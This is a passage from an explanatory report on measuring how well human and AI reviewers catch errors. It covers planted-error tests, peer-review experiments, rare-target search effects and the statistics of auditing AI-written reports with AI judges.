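*e*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

For a text with 200 claims, 10 of them false, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

| | Hit rate of 45% | Hit rate of 85% |
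|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| True claims accepted | 180.5 | 180.5 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The shop should not weight the two hit rates equally, because natural errors may not split evenly between those that fit the story and those that clash with it. If eight of the ten false claims fit, the overall hit rate is 53%, not 65%, and 2.5% of the accepted claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims before the review.

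A firmer answer takes many more planted errors. With 100 fitting errors and the same hit rate, the interval narrows to 36–55%, and with 400 it narrows to 40–50%. To compare two hit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula for the number of errors of each kind is

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

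| Hit rate for fitting errors | Hit rate for clashing errors | Planted errors needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 85% | About 20 |
| 45% | 70% | About 60 |
| 45% | 55% | About 390 |

A single shop could therefore detect a very large effect of fit, but would probably have to pool its results with others to detect a small one.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have used planted errors to test peer reviewers, the experts who advise editors on whether to publish a paper. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues reported that 221 reviewers of a deliberately weakened paper commented on an average of only two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected how many errors they found.

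*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial that assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. The researchers put nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% each time.

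Training helped reviewers a little, but only temporarily. According to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group after training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

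These hit rates may be somewhat too low, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the others. But this can't explain all the misses. Among reviewers who did not reject the paper, fewer than 40% mentioned the error that reviewers found most often, biased randomisation (an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments). *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier study in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the conclusions of an invented manuscript did not follow from its results. They could have discovered this from the manuscript alone.

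One experiment comes close to measuring the effect of fit. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes how Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of an invented clinical trial. One version reported a positive main result, and the other reported no difference between the treatments. Each version contained five planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They also scored the identical methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*.

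So the account around an error can affect whether a reviewer finds it, even when the error does not change. However, a positive result does not make a particular error fit the story better. Reviewers may have been more lenient with a paper whose result they liked, which would also explain the higher score for the methods. The published summaries give no false-alarm rates, which could have helped settle this.

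Planted errors have also exposed weak review of AI output in routine medical work. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors.

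### When errors are rare

A test can overestimate the hit rate if it contains more errors than ordinary work does. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target in crowded images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff replicated the result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and offered a more hopeful explanation. Their 20 participants looked for tools among other objects, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

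| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They averaged less than three seconds per image, so their mistakes may have little in common with those of someone who reads a report for ten minutes. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity.

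Other studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to hasty key presses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) used millions of searches to study extremely rare targets. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

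These experiments used images rather than written claims. The nearest evidence for reports comes from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against companies' financial filings. When the instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment tested only one model, but it shows how expecting few errors can cause a reviewer to skip checks.

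A second opinion may not help when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. The same thing would happen with fitting errors at the shop. If three reviewers each have an independent 45% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least two catch it is

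0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55 = 0.43

or 43%. If the shop instead follows up every claim that any of the three flags, the hit rate rises to 83%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14%.

To keep its test realistic, the shop could plant an error in only one report in 20. It would then need 800 reviews to include 40 planted errors, so a busy shop might accept a less realistic test.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

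Planted errors can improve a review as well as measure it. Many countries require airport screening systems that add images of weapons to scans of real luggage, as Becker and colleagues describe. Screeners who spot an added weapon learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low must have more training.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters. Adding trials with a planted target, followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials without raising false alarms. The planted targets seem to have worked by making targets feel more common.

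Epping and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off among 290 people who labelled blood cells online. Some images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. They were mixed with images without known answers, in which 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

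### What an audit costs

An audit estimates how many claims are false, whether or not it finds each one. The simplest method is to check a random sample against the sources. Another is to have an AI judge check everything and to correct for its mistakes, which Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, analysed in October 2026. If the judge flags a share *f* of the claims, the share that is false is

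*e* = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*h* − *a*)

In the 200-claim text, a judge with a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag about 14 claims, or 7%. The formula gives (0.07 − 0.05) ÷ (0.45 − 0.05) = 5%, which is the correct error rate.

But people must first measure *h* and *a*, and a small gap between them magnifies any measurement error. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to academic questions, giving 56 writer-judge pairs. Only six pairs would have needed fewer human checks to measure the judge than to estimate the writer's accuracy directly. On questions with images, none would have.

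A judge with high accuracy can still be a poor choice. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

Running the judge also costs money, so for the six promising pairs it saves money only if each human check costs more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. If an engineer who earns $60 an hour takes two minutes to compare a claim with the log, each check costs $2, and the judge would be cheaper for four of the six pairs. These figures leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's hit rate. Planted errors could supply those answers cheaply, if they resemble natural ones.

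People who check answers directly should not concentrate on the doubtful ones. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when they took the same number from every group.

At some point the shop may want to stop reviewing altogether. Lijo calculates that to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below a given level, the shop needs a run of consecutive error-free reports equal to about 3 divided by that level. For a level of 0.85%, that is 352 reports. This holds if the checks catch every error. If they catch only 45% of errors, the shop would need about 780.

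Lijo also proposes a break-even point for weighing time against errors. Suppose 5% of reports contain a false diagnosis, and opening the log takes ten minutes per report but raises the share of false diagnoses caught from 45% to 85%. Skipping the log then lets through 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 more false diagnoses per report. This saves time overall only if each additional missed diagnosis takes up less than 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 minutes of the shop's time.

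### How a planted test can mislead

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. If the shop planted only clashing errors, it would measure a hit rate of 85% and put that into the audit formula. With 7% of claims flagged, it would estimate that 2.5% of all claims were false, half the true figure.

Realistic errors are hard to write, as Fox and colleagues found when they removed facts from medical notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The type of error also mattered. When eight LLM judge designs scored a flawed note and its correct version, they gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs if it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% if a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Cut-off scores that worked on the planted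 errors did not work on notes from commercial products.

To find errors to plant, the shop could have somebody fully compare a random sample of its old reports with the log. This is better than reusing only the errors that reviewers caught, which will be the easy ones to spot.

Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, 160 students searched for two rare letters. When all the planted targets were one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. If the shop plants only wrong times, its reviewers may get better at checking times and still overlook a false cause. The shop should vary the errors and occasionally test reviewers with a kind it has never planted before.

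The hardest errors to test for are those that nobody involved would think of. Suppose the server's clock is wrong, and the AI system that writes the reports, the person who plants the errors and the reviewer all trust it. No planted error will involve the clock. If the clock causes four in ten natural errors, and reviewers catch none of these but 85% of the others, the test will show a hit rate of 85% when the true rate is 51%.

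Human checks of an AI judge can fail in the same way. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for people's mistakes, but the correction works only if the person and the judge err independently. If the same plausible story convinces both, they will agree on the false claim, and the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

An outsider who uses different records can expose some of these shared mistakes. The shop could occasionally ask an engineer from another team to use the card company's records to investigate a failure, without seeing the report or the server log. If the engineer puts the first failed payment at a different time, the shop has found an error that it could not have planted in its test.
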